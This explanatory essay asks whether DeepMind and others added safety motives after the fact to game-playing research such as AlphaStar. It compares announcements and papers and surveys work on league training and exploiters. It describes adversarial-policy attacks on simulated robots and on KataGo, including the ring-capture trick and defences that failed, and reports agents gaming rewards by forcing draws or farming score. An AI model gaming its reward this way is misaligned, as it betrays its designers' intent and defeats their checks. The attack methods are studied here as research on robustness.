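# Were safety motives added after the fact to game-playing and multi-agent AI research?

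## What does the charge say, and what evidence would prove it?

Researchers in game-playing AI build systems that play games, from chess and Go to video games such as StarCraft. Multi-agent researchers study several AI systems that compete, bargain or work together, often inside a game. DeepMind, a London laboratory that opened in 2010 and now belongs to Google, made its name with such work. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained a team of agents to play the video game Dota 2. In some of their blog posts and press releases, the laboratories said the work would help make AI safer. Critics suspect them of retroactive safety framing, which means giving safety as a reason for research that was started for other reasons. They suspect the laboratories did this to make the research look better or to win support for it.

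### Why laboratories train AI on games

Games suit AI research because they have rules and a score, programs can practise as much as computing power allows, losing harms nobody, and human champions provide a standard for comparison. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account of its work with games, begins with a network that learned 49 Atari games from raw pixels. It then covers AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and AlphaStar, which reached the top league of StarCraft II players in 2019. The reasons it gives for this work are mostly to understand intelligence, build more capable and general systems, and apply the methods to science, as with the protein-folding system AlphaFold. DeepMind (2019) called games like StarCraft an excellent training ground because players must make difficult decisions with limited information and over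 several timescales.

Most of these systems rest on reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the outcomes of its actions. The system, or agent, observes the state of the game, picks an action and receives a reward. In many games the reward is zero until the last move, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward:

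E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The designers choose what earns a reward. An agent that wins by a trick nobody wanted scores as well as one that wins as intended, which is one reason people who worry about safety became interested in reinforcement learning.

In self-play, the system practises against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned Go this way, without any human games. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the wider case, in which several learning systems affect one another. Each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing.

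Robustness means continuing to perform well in unfamiliar situations or against unfamiliar opponents. In game papers it usually means being hard to beat, which researchers can measure by a strategy's exploitability, or how much an opponent can gain by playing the best possible reply to it. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins every round. An agent that picks each move at random, with equal chances, has an exploitability of 0.

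### Where safety research parts from capability research

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) defines AI safety broadly as getting AI systems to avoid risks, whether the system is a self-driving car or a machine far more intelligent than people. Alignment is narrower and means getting a system to try, or to manage, to do what some person or institution wants. Existential safety concerns only risks on the scale of human extinction. A game result might be relevant to one of these and not the others, so an announcement's promise of "safety" is hard to check unless it specifies which kind.

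Capability research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, and it overlaps with safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), a study of safety benchmarks, points out that a more capable system causes fewer random accidents but could also do more harm in the wrong hands. It proposes asking whether a technique improves safety more than it improves everything else. By that standard, a StarCraft AI that plays better and makes fewer blunders is a capability result, even though making fewer blunders is safer in the everyday sense.

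The use of a game does not show whether safety was an original motive for the research. In late 2017, Fortune (2017) described DeepMind tests that ran learning algorithms in simple two-dimensional grid games to see whether they would stray from safe behaviour as they improved. The aims included finding out how to turn off a system that becomes dangerous and how to prevent unintended side effects. Those experiments were designed from the start to study safety, and a reader could tell this from the design alone, without an announcement.

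### Who has made the charge

No one appears to have published a general version of the charge against game-playing and multi-agent research. Critics have made it in comments on single results, such as AlphaStar, and the fuller arguments are about related subjects.

One of these arguments supplied the term "safety-washing", which means presenting work that mainly advances capabilities as progress in safety. The term is based on greenwashing, in which companies make themselves look kinder to the environment than they are. *Safetywashing* (Scholl, 2022) urged people in the field to adopt it. Scholl expected that as alignment attracted more money and attention, more people would have an incentive to pass their projects off as helpful to it. The example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every software interface in the world and advertised this as the "safest path to general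 intelligence". Scholl allowed that some greenwashing comes from people who earnestly care about the environment, so the term does not by itself accuse anyone of lying. Safety-washing also differs from retroactive framing, because a company can do it from its first day.

*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by someone who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, comes closest to making the charge in general terms, though it is about language models. The writer argues that alignment researchers helped the leading companies to "push hard on the path to AGI under the banner of safety". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people in all areas. One example is WebGPT, an OpenAI project that let a language model browse the web. John Schulman, who worked on it, argued that it could be seen as alignment research because a model that can look things up may be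 more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined, and the project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

The essay also explains why such reasons are easy to find. The future could go many ways, and almost any line of research helps in some of them, so a researcher with a strong incentive can usually find a future in which the preferred project does good. This applies to games as much as to chatbots. But the ease of rationalising doesn't show that any particular team did it.

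The essay's argument is also hard to apply to games. The writer recalls various people at DeepMind arguing that language models were a safer route to AGI than the laboratory's own emphasis on reinforcement learning. The writer judges that they were mainly "finding rationalizations for things they wanted to do anyway". But their safety argument counted against the style of research that had produced the game results, so a critic of game research has to make the case from that field's own record.

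### Three claims in one

The charge combines three claims, about timing, substance and use. Critics say that safety was not among the reasons for starting the work, that the experiments do not test a safety property, and that the laboratory won approval or resources by talking about safety. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A team might take up StarCraft for the challenge, notice halfway through that its training method is good at finding weaknesses in other systems, and report this truthfully. Another team might start out sincerely wanting to prevent conflict between machines, then run experiments that measure nothing related to that goal.

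Critch's criticism of multi-agent reinforcement learning is about the substance of the work and makes no claim about anyone's motives or about dates. Critch gave the field 2 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, because companies will most likely use it to deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines, which might themselves endanger society. Critch thought the most promising projects were those that get separately trained agents to cooperate in a competitive setting, but saw a risk that even there machines would learn to collude and leave people out. Critch gave the field 6 out of 10 for educational value, because it lets researchers see for themselves how hard it is to make groups of agents behave well.

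Game papers most often use safety language when they discuss robustness. Critch rated research on robustness to changed conditions even lower, at 1 out of 10, because he expected companies to use it to release products sooner. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the discussion beneath the essay that the effect depends on how companies decide when to release a system. If they release it once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, better robustness only brings the date forward, but if they weigh reliability against speed and other qualities, better robustness gives the public a more reliable system. Critch replied that reliability dominates these decisions so heavily that the first description is roughly right. A laboratory's claim that robustness in a game contributes to safety holds only if the second description is closer to the truth and the robustness carries over outside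 the game.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* describes a trade-off in designing experiments on cooperation. Researchers can easily classify behaviour as cooperative or fair in simple games, but the results generalise poorly to complicated situations. In complex games, they have trouble telling whether an agent is cooperative or just good at reasoning. An experiment can therefore fail to support a safety claim even if the researchers made the claim in good faith.

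Jaques challenges the sceptics in a 2026 talk, *LLM Safety is a Multi-agent Problem*. The talk argues that current safety training treats the user of a language model as a fixed part of the environment, whereas real users adapt to the model's answers and look for the reply that gets them what they want. Jaques proposes using multi-agent reinforcement learning for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. If this works, methods that developed around games are useful for safety, which would refute much of the critics' argument on substance. It would not affect their argument about timing, because a use found in 2026 doesn't show why researchers began in 2017.

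As for use, Ren and colleagues describe three ways in which capability work comes to be seen as safety work. Research from safety teams or famous safety researchers gets the label by association, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities paper. Companies report flattering measures for public relations, especially under pressure from the public or regulators. Researchers applying for grants describe their work in terms the funder likes. These routes are plausible, but Ren and colleagues describe them in general terms without tracing a case of each. To prove the claim about use in a given instance, a critic has to find somebody who approved a project, funded it or dropped an objection to it at least partly because of the safety argument.

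### What "after the fact" can mean

Research projects last for years, and researchers can add a safety reason at several points. In the mildest case, they add it after the project has begun but before anyone knows how it will turn out. Proving this requires early documents, such as proposals, budget requests and talks, that don't mention safety, and later ones that do. This deserves little blame, because researchers often learn what their work is good for while they are doing it, and a reason added early enough can still change which experiments they run.

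A safety reason added after the result is known is more damaging, because it cannot have shaped the experiments. Interim papers, drafts and evaluation plans from the middle of the project can help show whether this happened. The experiments are also evidence, because researchers with a safety question in mind would normally have chosen some measurement, comparison or test opponent to answer it. If every measurement in a paper is a win rate or a rating, the safety reason probably played no part in the design, even if the researchers privately hoped the work would help with safety.

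The third possibility is that somebody added the reason after the researchers had written the paper. Anyone can check for this by comparing the paper with the announcement, and critics of game research have mostly relied on that comparison. It is also the easiest evidence to misread, because a sentence that first appears in the announcement may have come from a press officer, or from a researcher who had held the view for years and found no room for it in a technical article. The comparison shows when a reason was first stated publicly, which may be long after the researchers first held it.

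### Ranking the evidence

For questions of timing and motive, the sources fall roughly into the following order, from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dated internal documents | Which reasons people gave one another before the result existed | Whether they believed them; an email can itself be a sales pitch |
| Early project papers | Which reasons the researchers put on record at the outset | Reasons that they kept to themselves |
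| Successive versions of a paper | When a passage about safety came in or went out | Who wanted the change, and why |
| The final paper | What the experiments measured | When the safety reason arose |
| The announcement | How the laboratory wanted the public to see the work | Whether the researchers shared that view |
| Press coverage | What reached the public, and sometimes an interview | The laboratory's exact words and reasoning |

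For substance, the order changes and the final paper ranks first because it contains the experiments. For use, the best evidence is testimony or correspondence from whoever made the decision. Press coverage ranks near the bottom for every question. The Fortune article on the grid games, for instance, took its description of the tests from a Bloomberg report.

A change of emphasis between versions of a paper is good evidence of how the work was presented but rather poor evidence of motive, because authors often re-pitch papers for different readers. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, opens with the growing interest in AI safety. What is plainly the same study, by the same twelve people, appears on the programme of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, as *Quantifying the Bitter Lesson*. That version opens with the tendency of benchmark scores to rise with the scale of models.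 A suspicious reader could take one opening for the original motive and the other for packaging, but both full titles contain the word "safety" and the central finding is the same.

A paper's failure to mention safety is even weaker evidence. Scientific papers have length limits and conventions, and authors seldom list every reason they took up a subject. Suppose, purely for illustration, that nine in ten papers by authors without a safety motive don't mention safety, and neither do seven in ten papers by authors with one. A reader who starts at even odds and then finds no mention of safety should be only about 56 per cent confident that the authors had no safety motive. The omission would count for much more in a document where a safety-minded author would almost certainly have mentioned safety, such as an application to a safety funder or an internal memo listing the reasons for a project.

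People at the same laboratory also have different reasons for their work. According to *What just happened?*, Shane Legg gave talks warning of the risks of AGI before helping to found DeepMind. Legg later set up its technical AGI safety team and also a secretive AGI team, which trained agents to control characters in virtual worlds. For a while the AGI team was building a huge game-world called Gaia, in which agents were to hunt and eat one another and so retrace parts of evolution. The writer doubts that anything came of it. This history rules out the crudest form of the charge, that DeepMind had no interest in safety until its publicists introduced the idea. It does not connect Legg's concern to any particular experiment, and the fact that Legg set up both teams shows how little a founder's views reveal about why a given project went ahead.

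The essay is itself evidence of a kind missing from the table, an insider's memory. Insiders heard arguments that nobody wrote down, but their memories are fallible. The writer qualifies several details with "if I recall correctly", cannot remember who first argued that language models were the safer route, and has no clear memory of how the ChatGPT team justified its launch in safety terms. In places the essay relies on conduct instead. It argues that researchers who were truly afraid of reinforcement learning would have hesitated to pioneer its use on language models, yet alignment researchers at all three leading companies did pioneer it. Conduct that contradicts a stated reason is useful evidence because it does not depend on anyone's candour. But the inference assumes that the same people held the fear and did the work, and that they saw both forms of reinforcement learning as equally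 dangerous.

To prove the timing claim outright, a critic would want both a proposal that gives the reasons for a project without mentioning safety and a later message in which somebody suggests adding it. A laboratory could answer with a plan, dated before the result, that gives safety as a reason and names an experiment chosen to test it.

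## What did DeepMind say about safety when it presented AlphaStar?

DeepMind announced AlphaStar twice in 2019 and made a claim about safety each time. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Both players act at the same time, and neither can see parts of the map that their own units have not reached. The first announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), came out on 24 January. A month earlier, the system had beaten two professional players, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, by five games to nil each.

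On 30 October, DeepMind published a second announcement. By then AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players on Battle.net, the game's official server. The journal Nature published the scientific paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), online the same day.

### How "may" became "will"

In January, DeepMind wrote that some of AlphaStar's training methods "may prove useful in the study of safe and robust AI". It explained that AI systems can go wrong in many ways, and that StarCraft professionals had easily beaten earlier programs by finding inventive ways to provoke mistakes. It wrote that AlphaStar's training finds the approaches that are "most reliable and least likely to go wrong". DeepMind said it was excited by the potential of such methods to make AI in general safer, particularly in fields like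 energy, where a system has to cope with rare and complicated situations.

In October, DeepMind wrote that the techniques "will help further the safety and robustness of AI systems in general". In January, it had said only that they "may" help in studying safe AI systems. It also dropped the argument and the example of energy. Later in the October sentence, DeepMind was more cautious about uses outside games, writing that the techniques, "we hope, may serve to advance our research in real-world domains". It thus expressed more confidence that AlphaStar would make AI in general safer than that it would help the company's own research outside games. This is odd, because a technique has to work outside games before it can make anything there safer.

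In the nine months between the announcements, the team restricted how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see at once, trained it to play all three races, and tested it against the public. It also rebuilt the training around agents meant to expose weaknesses in other agents, which makes the safety claim more plausible than it was in January. But the team reported no tests of the techniques outside StarCraft, so it had no new evidence about "AI systems in general".

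Vinyals and colleagues make no safety claim in the Nature paper, and the word "safety" never appears in the authors' version. They end by discussing personal assistants, self-driving cars and robotics, and conclude that general-purpose learning methods "may have a substantial effect on complex real-world problems". They also mention that agents in the real world may meet "unexpected strategies or complex edge cases". DeepMind had used the phrase "complex edge cases" in January in its argument about safety and energy, so part of that argument remains in the paper, as a remark about where the methods might be useful.

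DeepMind first made a public safety claim about AlphaStar in January 2019, seven months before Nature received the manuscript on 30 August, which rules out the charge that a press officer added safety once the paper was finished. However, that claim came after AlphaStar's first victories. Largely the same researchers, led by Oriol Vinyals and David Silver, signed the paper and both announcements. They may have left safety out of the paper because they had not tested it, or because they saw no place for it in a technical article.

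### How league training works

DeepMind based its safety claim on league training, its method for choosing which opponents an agent practises against. Vinyals and colleagues first trained a neural network to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. This network already played better than 84% of ranked players. Every agent in the league started as a copy of it and then improved by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

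Plain self-play has a known weakness in games like StarCraft, where strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that always trains against its latest version can cycle through these strategies, forgetting how to beat the earlier ones. An older remedy, fictitious self-play, trains the agent against an equal mixture of all its earlier versions. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this mixture approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. But much of the training is wasted, because most early versions are so weak that the agent beats them nearly every time and learns nothing.

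League training keeps the old versions but chooses among them. At intervals the system saves a copy of each agent in training. The copy stops learning and joins the league as a possible opponent. DeepMind trained 12 agents in parallel for 44 days and ended up with almost 900 of these frozen players. An agent A meets a frozen player B with probability

P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]), where f(x) = (1 − x)^p

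The sum is over all candidate opponents C. Since x is A's chance of winning, 1 − x is its chance of not winning. The exponent p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents.

Suppose A beats three frozen players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and p is 2. The values of f are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add to 0.90. Dividing each value by this total gives selection probabilities of about 1%, 28% and 71%, whereas an equal mixture would give each player a third. A player that A always beats has a value of 0 and is never selected.

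This rule matters most for rare strategies. If one frozen player out of hundreds has a trick that defeats A, and opponents are chosen with equal probability, A would rarely face that player and could ignore the trick with little effect on its average result. Under the league's rule, A faces that player repeatedly until it learns to counter the trick. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as approximately improving an agent's worst result instead of its average. For struggling agents, they switch to f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of similar strength. In the example, the probabilities would then be 18%, 50% and 32%.

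The league contains three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, are the ones DeepMind later entered in games against people. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against frozen players chosen by the rule. The remaining 15% are against old main agents they can no longer beat and frozen copies of main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, train to beat the main agents. When an exploiter beats all three in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the system adds a frozen copy of it to the league. It then resets the exploiter to the original imitator, which has to find a weakness all over again.
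- **League exploiters**, two for each race, train against frozen players from the whole league and look for strategies that none of them can beat. After the system saves a copy, it resets the exploiter with a probability of one in four.

An exploiter only has to give the main agents something to practise against, so its strategy can be poor against everyone else. Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft* gives an example. Wünsch, who by then was working with the team, showed the reporter a match in which AlphaStar used a single unit to plug the gap in a defensive wall of buildings. The reporter asked whether this came from the exploiters. Vinyals credited reinforcement learning in general and "especially" the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably have slipped through an imperfect wall.

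DeepMind did not mention exploiters in its January announcement. In the league it described, each agent had its own goal, such as beating one particular competitor or winning with many units of a certain type. In October, DeepMind said it had developed the later method because even fictitious self-play had failed to produce strong agents. It designed the exploiters to make AlphaStar play better, and any benefit for safety was a by-product.

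### What the researchers measured as robustness

Vinyals and colleagues reported several tests of robustness, all within StarCraft. For one, they trained a separate set of opponents, without exploiters, to follow 17 strategies that people had picked as interesting, such as an early rush with cannons or flying units. The main agents did not train against these opponents. A strategy counted as beaten if the main agent won more than 80 of 160 games, and the share of beaten strategies rose steadily during training. (The graph's caption describes the opposite, but the axis label and the text make the meaning clear.) This is fair evidence that AlphaStar could handle strategies it had not practised against, but the standard was low, since an agent could pass while losing almost half its games.

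In another test, the researchers measured forgetting under four ways of choosing opponents, using a simplified setting with one map, one race and no exploiters. They recorded each agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess, and its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
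| Latest agents only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced an agent almost as strong as the best one, but that agent lost more than half its games against at least one earlier version of itself. The ratings alone did not show this weakness. With fictitious self-play, the agent won 69% of its games against the earlier version it found hardest to beat. The league's rule reached about the same figure with a stronger agent.

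The best evidence that the exploiters helped comes from comparing whole leagues. A league's score was the share of games it could expect to win if both leagues used their best mixture of agents against each other. A league with only main agents scored 6%. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 62%. The main agents' rating also rose, from 1,540 to 1,693 and then to 1,824. Training against exploiters therefore made AlphaStar's league much harder to exploit, at least for other leagues that DeepMind had trained in the same way.

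In the full league, Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. They found about three million cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents. The newer main agents almost always beat the older ones, so they had largely avoided the circular learning that the league was meant to prevent.

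All these opponents came from DeepMind's own training. AlphaStar also played outsiders on Battle.net, but under conditions that made it hard to exploit, because it used anonymous accounts and the players, who had agreed to take part, did not know when they were facing it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests after 50 games because players had identified the accounts. In the final round AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games, a good record on a server that matches players of similar strength.

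However, exploitability depends on the best possible reply to a strategy, and an opponent who plays a single game has no chance to search for that reply. Someone who knew they were facing the same program repeatedly could try different tricks until one worked, then repeat it. DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaStar's tests on Battle.net "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". The January matches didn't settle the question either, because DeepMind drew agents from a mixture without replacement, so a professional never met the same one twice.

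There were signs at the time that determined opponents would find weaknesses to exploit in AlphaStar. Komincz, one of the professionals who lost to it in December 2018, told DeepMind for the October announcement that he could still spot some of its weaknesses. In *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) reported a rough consensus that AlphaStar had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game but won through very good control of its units. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers later trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, a leading Go program built on DeepMind's methods, and how the new program won most of their games.

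### What "go wrong" meant

In 2019, a commenter on an online forum about AI risk raised a more basic objection to the January claim. The commenter pointed out that "go wrong" still meant losing the game. League training does find the least exploitable of the agents it has produced, but the commenter could not see how this helped with goal specification (stating a goal so that it captures what people really want) or with keeping a system safe as it becomes more capable.

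The design of the league supports this objection. The main reward depended on the result of the game, and the extra rewards, which encouraged agents to follow human strategies, had nothing to do with safety. Wünsch told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar sometimes blew up its own units with an area attack. Training would discourage this only to the extent that it made a loss more likely. The exploiters could find ways to make a main agent lose, but they could not detect when it won in a way its designers would dislike.

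Something like this had already happened with the January version. Wünsch described its style as "a little bit degenerate" because it often relied on one favoured unit and a single, perfectly executed attack, which the rules allowed. On 29 January, DeepMind added a note beneath a chart of playing speeds, admitting that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either professional. Most of the forum discussion was about this chart, and the safety passage got little attention. More practice against stronger opponents would not have solved the problem, because the fast attacks won games. DeepMind had to change the rules, limiting AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and restricting its view of the map. Wünsch saw more varied strategies soon after the speed limits came in. League training can make a system better at reaching its goal, but people still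 have to notice when the goal or the rules are wrong.

The commenter also suggested, more charitably, that the DeepMind team might have been thinking of red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its failures. This is a reasonable description of what exploiters do, since they automatically search for failures and the main agents then train against what they find. Jaques later proposed something similar for language models.

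To use the idea elsewhere, engineers would need a simulation in which failures do no harm and a way for a computer to score them. StarCraft provides both, along with an opponent, and Vinyals and colleagues recommend their league methods only for "any multiplayer domain". An electricity grid, which would fit DeepMind's example of energy, has no opponent, so its engineers would have to invent one. They might use a program that chooses which power lines fail and when demand surges, and reward it for the damage it causes. That seems feasible, but DeepMind described no such experiment in either announcement. On this reading, the January statement that the methods "may prove useful" in studying safety was defensible, but the experiments did not justify saying "will" in October.

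### How the press used the safety sentence

Readers in October saw the firmer sentence. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* quoted it word for word and without comment, and Space.com carried the same text under the same headline. Some of PC Gamer's other quotations differ from the current announcement. In one, the exploiters "take one for the team", a phrase that no longer appears. This suggests that DeepMind later revised the announcement but left the safety sentence unchanged.

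The clearest case of retroactive safety framing in the coverage of AlphaStar came from a journalist. DeepMind had said that the techniques would help with safety. In *DeepMind AlphaStar AI attains StarCraft II Grandmaster level*, written for the technology site Hexus, Tyson (2019) presented this expected benefit as the reason for the whole project. Tyson wrote that the development of AlphaStar "is really only propelled by the deeper need" to further safety and robustness, then repeated the rest of DeepMind's sentence.

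Reporters who spoke to the researchers reported other reasons for the work. Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), which drew on a press briefing, listed possible uses in drug research, weather forecasting, factory management and self-driving vehicles. It also raised one possible harm, military use. Silver replied that the company's policy was never to help develop military applications, and that the game was too far removed from real warfare for AlphaStar to have an immediate military use. Silver told Rock Paper Shotgun that DeepMind was ultimately asking whether it could acquire "the level of intelligence and general learning capabilities that humans have", and that games were a place to start demonstrating this.

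Journalists choose what to print, so neither article proves that the researchers never mentioned safety. But Silver was one of the project's two leaders, and his stated purpose was to make AI more capable.

### What DeepMind said before there was a result

Tyson's account of the motive can be checked against two posts that DeepMind published before AlphaStar existed, neither of which gives a safety reason. In *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, Vinyals (2016) announced a collaboration with Blizzard Entertainment, the company that makes StarCraft, and called the game a "useful bridge to the messiness of the real-world". He said an agent would need memory, long-term planning and the ability to adapt, and that these skills might eventually transfer to real tasks. Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds (2017) presented the finished tools the following August in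 *DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment* and gave similar reasons. They wanted to test agents in games that people play well and that nobody had designed for AI research.

The scientific paper that accompanied the release does not give safety as a motive either. In *StarCraft II*, Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) argued that researchers need tasks beyond the reach of current methods, and that StarCraft is one because it has hidden information, an enormous choice of actions and a long delay between a decision and its consequences. They also listed advantages of computer games for research, including clear measures of success and plenty of data. Another advantage is that outsiders set the difficulty, so researchers cannot make the task easier to suit their own programs. The long-term objective was to defeat the best human players.

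The paper doesn't mention safety, and the omission is somewhat more significant than usual because the results were relevant to the subject. The researchers first trained simple agents on the full game with rewards for winning, drawing and losing. None developed a workable strategy, even against the easiest built-in opponent. The most successful agent learned to lift its buildings off the ground and move them out of range, which made it hard for the opponent to win before the 30-minute limit, when the game counted as a draw.

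The researchers then tried rewarding agents with the game's running score, which rises as a player collects resources. Most of these agents let their workers keep mining and built nothing.

In both experiments the agents earned reward without doing what the designers wanted. DeepMind's own grid-game tests from the same year show that safety researchers were already interested in this kind of failure. Vinyals and colleagues discussed the two results only as evidence that StarCraft is hard. A team that had chosen the game partly to study safety would probably have pointed out the connection. Some of the paper's 25 authors, seven of whom were from Blizzard, may have cared about safety without writing about it here.

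Safety first appears in the project's public documents in January 2019, after AlphaStar had beaten two professionals. DeepMind said then that the methods might be useful for safety, but it did not say in either announcement that safety was why it had taken up StarCraft.

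## Did self-play turn out to make AI systems more robust?

DeepMind's safety claim for AlphaStar rests on the idea that a system that has practised against enough opponents will have few weaknesses left. Since 2019, researchers have tested this by training programs solely to beat self-play systems, and they have mostly succeeded, even against Go programs that no human could beat at ordinary play. Other researchers have since applied the same idea to language models, with moderate gains in safety.

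### What the theory promises

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium protects each player against every opponent, including ones they have never met. Call the equilibrium strategies a\* and b\*, and let u be the first player's expected payoff. If the second player could push u below its equilibrium level by switching to some other strategy b, the switch would be a gain, and at an equilibrium neither player can gain by changing alone. Therefore

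u(a\*, b) ≥ u(a\*, b\*) for every strategy b

An equilibrium strategy can lose to bad luck, but it has no weakness for an opponent to exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far a pair of strategies falls short of this by averaging exploitability over the players. The average is zero only at an equilibrium.

In small games, a computer can calculate the exact best reply to a strategy. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so researchers have to train an attacker against the strategy and see how often the attacker wins. That win rate is a minimum measure of how exploitable the strategy is, but a failed attack proves little, because a better attacker might exist.

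Fictitious self-play approaches an equilibrium in theory, but the proof assumes that the learner finds the best reply to its past opponents at every step. A neural network finds only an approximate reply and learns from the positions that arise in its own games. If a program and its copies share a blind spot, none of them will exploit it, so training may never correct it.

### Attacks on simulated robots

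In May 2019, between DeepMind's two AlphaStar announcements, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues posted *Adversarial Policies*, which showed that such blind spots exist. They attacked simulated robots that OpenAI had released. The robots had learned contests such as penalty kicks and sumo by playing against older versions of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps.

The researchers froze each victim and trained an attacker against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. Because a frozen victim doesn't learn, it is effectively part of the attacker's environment, so the researchers could use ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker could observe what the victim did but had no access to its network, and was rewarded only for winning.

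In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time. The attacker, in the same role, won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then did worse against the ordinary blocker but beat the attacker 99% of the time. It had been falling because it could see the attacker's position.

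The attack was less effective elsewhere. In sumo, where a fall meant immediate defeat, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim usually fell while trying to tackle it, but the attacker did worse than an ordinary opponent against two other victims. It also did poorly when the robots had simpler, four-legged bodies.

Gleave and colleagues tried to defend the runner by training it further against the attacker, whose win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. They then trained a new attacker, which won at least as often as the first had, this time by tripping the runner. They still thought the defence was worth expanding to a growing pool of agents, with some training for a long time against one fixed opponent, which is close to what AlphaStar's exploiters do. So DeepMind was not the only group to think such training might make systems more reliable.

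### The attack on KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) by attacking KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They could query KataGo's network about any position but could not inspect its weights. Their attacker played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

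The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training it took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, but it didn't work when KataGo looked ahead. The researchers blocked the trick with a rule against early passing and trained a second attacker, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

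The researchers estimate that training the second attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With ten million steps, which can take more than an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost the ring.

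The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. This is a clear counterexample to what some theorists had argued, that such cycles become rare in real games as players get stronger, so self-play should become more dependable at high levels of skill.

People could use the attack too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would beat virtually anyone. Other people then used the same strategy against several other leading Go programs. The trained attacker was less successful against programs it had not practised on, winning only 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against another.

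### Three attempts to defend Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs, and newly trained attackers beat them all. Go should be one of the easiest places to make an AI system robust, because the programs play far better than people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the ring trick is simple enough to explain to a beginner. The table gives the attackers' win rates and their training budgets as a share of the defended program's.

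| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of training budget |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 75% at 4,096 search steps; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, against the final attacker | 59% at 4,096 steps; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| The same program, against a separately trained attacker | 81% at 512 steps; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% at 65,536 steps | 467% |

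KataGo's developer had introduced the first defence in December 2022, by starting a small fraction of self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. This stopped the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues found variations of the attack that still worked, and an unrelated trick that led a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason.

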